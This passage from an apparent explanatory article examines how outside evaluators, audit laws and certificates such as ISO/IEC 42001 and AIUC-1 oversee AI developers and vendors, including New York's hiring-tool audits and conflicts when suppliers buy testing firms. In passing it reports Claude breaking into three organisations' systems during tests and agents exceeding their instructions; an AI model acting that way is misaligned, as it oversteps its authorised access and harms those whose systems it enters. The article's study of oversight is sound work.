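METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz reasonably thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may make the models safer without telling outsiders much about them.

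| Evaluator | What it can see | Limits on publishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, documents and staff, but not customer data, privileged material or model design | Anthropic can redact narrow categories but has no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI can request redactions, and what staff say needs its confirmation or separate proof |
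| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Publishes some findings, but writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

None of them can order a developer to delay a model. They also won't test the bank's refund agent, though METR's work on agents that exceed their instructions is relevant to scope violations at any customer.

### The accord and the audit laws

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it and agreed to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling that promise, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible because the accord commits OpenAI to less than Altman had pledged. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still largely control what outsiders see, which risks they examine and what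 reaches the public.

The same article mentions an industry-wide investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. Unlike the evaluators, the FTC can legally compel a company to hand over documents. But it enforces the law on unfair or deceptive business practices, and it may not have staff who could judge a training run.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the accord, with annual audits of developers from 2028. An annual audit can establish whether a company follows its own safety rules, but it is a poor way to catch incidents. Claude's first break-in took place in April and came to light in July, and an auditor who visited each January could not have caught it until the following year.

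California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm, giving them a reason to volunteer. If developers could choose among the private bodies, those bodies would also have had a reason to be lenient, so much would have depended on how readily the attorney general withdrew approval. The 2025 version of AB 1405, another California bill, proposed a state register of auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. A register would help a bank check an auditor's record, but it would not require developers to hire an auditor.

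### What a certificate proves

Customers and vendors can also be audited, usually at their own request. The best-known certificate is for the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. An accredited certification body checks that an organisation has an AI policy, gives people defined responsibilities, assesses the risks of its systems and corrects problems. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year, and covers only the activities named in its scope.

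The standard concerns how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate is not evidence that any particular model gives correct answers. The bank could pass even if its refund agent got 6 of 300 disputes wrong, as long as the bank had measured the errors, decided what to do about them and kept records. It might fail with a more accurate agent if nobody had measured the error rate. Anthropic holds the certificate and says it provides independent validation of its risk frameworks, but Claude still got into three organisations' systems. The certificate may not have covered the tests. Even if it did, an auditor could find the procedure for supervising contractors sound without checking every contractor's internet connection.

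A bank that receives a vendor's certificate should read its scope first, because the certificate might cover the department that builds the vendor's governance platform but not the one that runs its guardrail.

AIUC-1 is narrower and focuses more on the product. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works on insurance for AI agents, and covers security, safety, reliability, data protection, accountability and harm to society. Certification includes technical tests in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, and they repeat these tests during the year. This gives a customer more than a review of documents would. The company also has some reason to want strict tests, because an insurer pays when a certified agent fails.

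But testers try a fairly general set of attacks and errors, which can't cover the bank's own refund rules. If the bank bought a certified agent and then gave it new tools, the earlier tests would provide little evidence of how it behaves with them. The bank would still need to test the agent on its 300 settled disputes.

Credo AI announced in September 2026 that it was adding AIUC-1 to its governance platform, and presented this as a stronger path to independent audit. Its software can help a customer collect the evidence, but the audit is independent only if someone other than Credo AI and the customer examines that evidence.

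### New York's hiring audits

New York City's audit requirement for certain automated hiring tools, in place since 2023, is the best available test of how such rules work. Employers that use these tools must have them independently audited for bias each year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants that the tools are in use.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, though it may face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

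Few employers have published the audits and notices that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The 373 employers without audit reports didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that says a recruiter always makes the final choice may conclude that it needs no audit, and applicants can't tell whether that's right.

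For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who work with the law. They concluded that the law had not created an effective system of audits. It didn't clearly define which tools it covered or who qualified as an independent auditor, so auditors, vendors and employers decided for themselves. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem is, but the low number of published reports fits the paper's account.

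Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department in charge had received two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. Enforcement that relies on complaints will get few of them, because rejected applicants rarely know that software assessed them.

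Illinois has an easier task in one respect, because only a few well-known companies develop the most advanced models, but it could still face the other difficulties. An auditor without the transcripts of test runs could not have found what Anthropic found in July, and the state needs staff with the time and skill to recognize a poor audit.

### Choosing and paying the examiner

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a doubtful fit for that standard because Anthropic will pay for its work directly, and the two have run a joint business group since a partnership they announced in December 2025. That business gives Accenture a direct interest in Claude's reputation. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with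 the developers they assess. Accenture's defenders could answer that it knows how large companies use AI and can supply far more staff than a non-profit. Its size might also help it stay independent, since losing one client would hurt it less. But Anthropic could choose a large firm without an interest in Claude's reputation.

METR's position is better because it took no payment from OpenAI, but it still depends on invitations. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations. In a proposal published the day before its access was announced, METR asks for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about what evaluators couldn't see.

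The companies have a serious argument for cooperation. An outsider with no ties to OpenAI could have learned what the agents did by examining Hugging Face's servers, but METR learned why they did it because OpenAI handed over the agents' reasoning. Developers might not share such material with an evaluator they distrusted. However, a developer can favour reviewers it finds easy to work with, and no one outside would notice. A legal duty to admit an auditor would remove part of this problem, provided that someone other than the developer had a say in choosing the auditor.

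Vendors have a similar conflict of interest with their clients. The bank pays for its governance platform, its ISO certificate and probably any review of its agent. A vendor whose product keeps finding embarrassing problems might lose the renewal to one whose product reports fewer. Accreditation bodies can withdraw their approval of certification bodies, but most governance vendors have no equivalent overseer. Gartner's assessment compares vendors' features, and independent tests like CeSIA's tests of filters are rare.

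### When a supplier buys the tester

Larger companies have also been buying the firms that customers used for a second opinion. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, which makes free software for testing AI applications and comparing models from different developers. Check Point, a security company, announced in September 2025 that it was buying the guardrail maker Lakera. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, bought Protect AI, the maker of LLM Guard.

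Promptfoo is the harder case, because OpenAI owns it and the bank may use it to choose between Claude and an OpenAI model. Crude cheating is unlikely, because the code is public and the bank can supply its own 300 disputes as questions. But OpenAI decides which features its programmers build next, so it could gradually favor its own models by delaying support for a competitor's newest model or tests that reveal weaknesses in its own.

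Check Point doesn't develop the models that Lakera's filter guards, so it has less reason to be lenient with any of them. The bigger concern for the bank is that Check Point could bundle the filter into a larger package, change it or withdraw it.

Owners like these can also pay for work that a small firm couldn't afford, such as employing people to update filters as attackers change their methods. Promptfoo's staff may learn things inside OpenAI that improve their tests for everyone, if OpenAI lets them publish. No one appears to have measured whether either firm's tools have improved or declined under new owners.

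According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Goodfire now works inside OpenAI as an assessor. A company that refused that much money probably values its independence, but it is still awkward for an evaluator to have a client that has tried to buy it and may try again.

The bank can protect itself with little effort by keeping its test questions and past results in a plain file that any tool can read. If it distrusts a tool's new owner, it can run the same questions through another tool and compare the answers.
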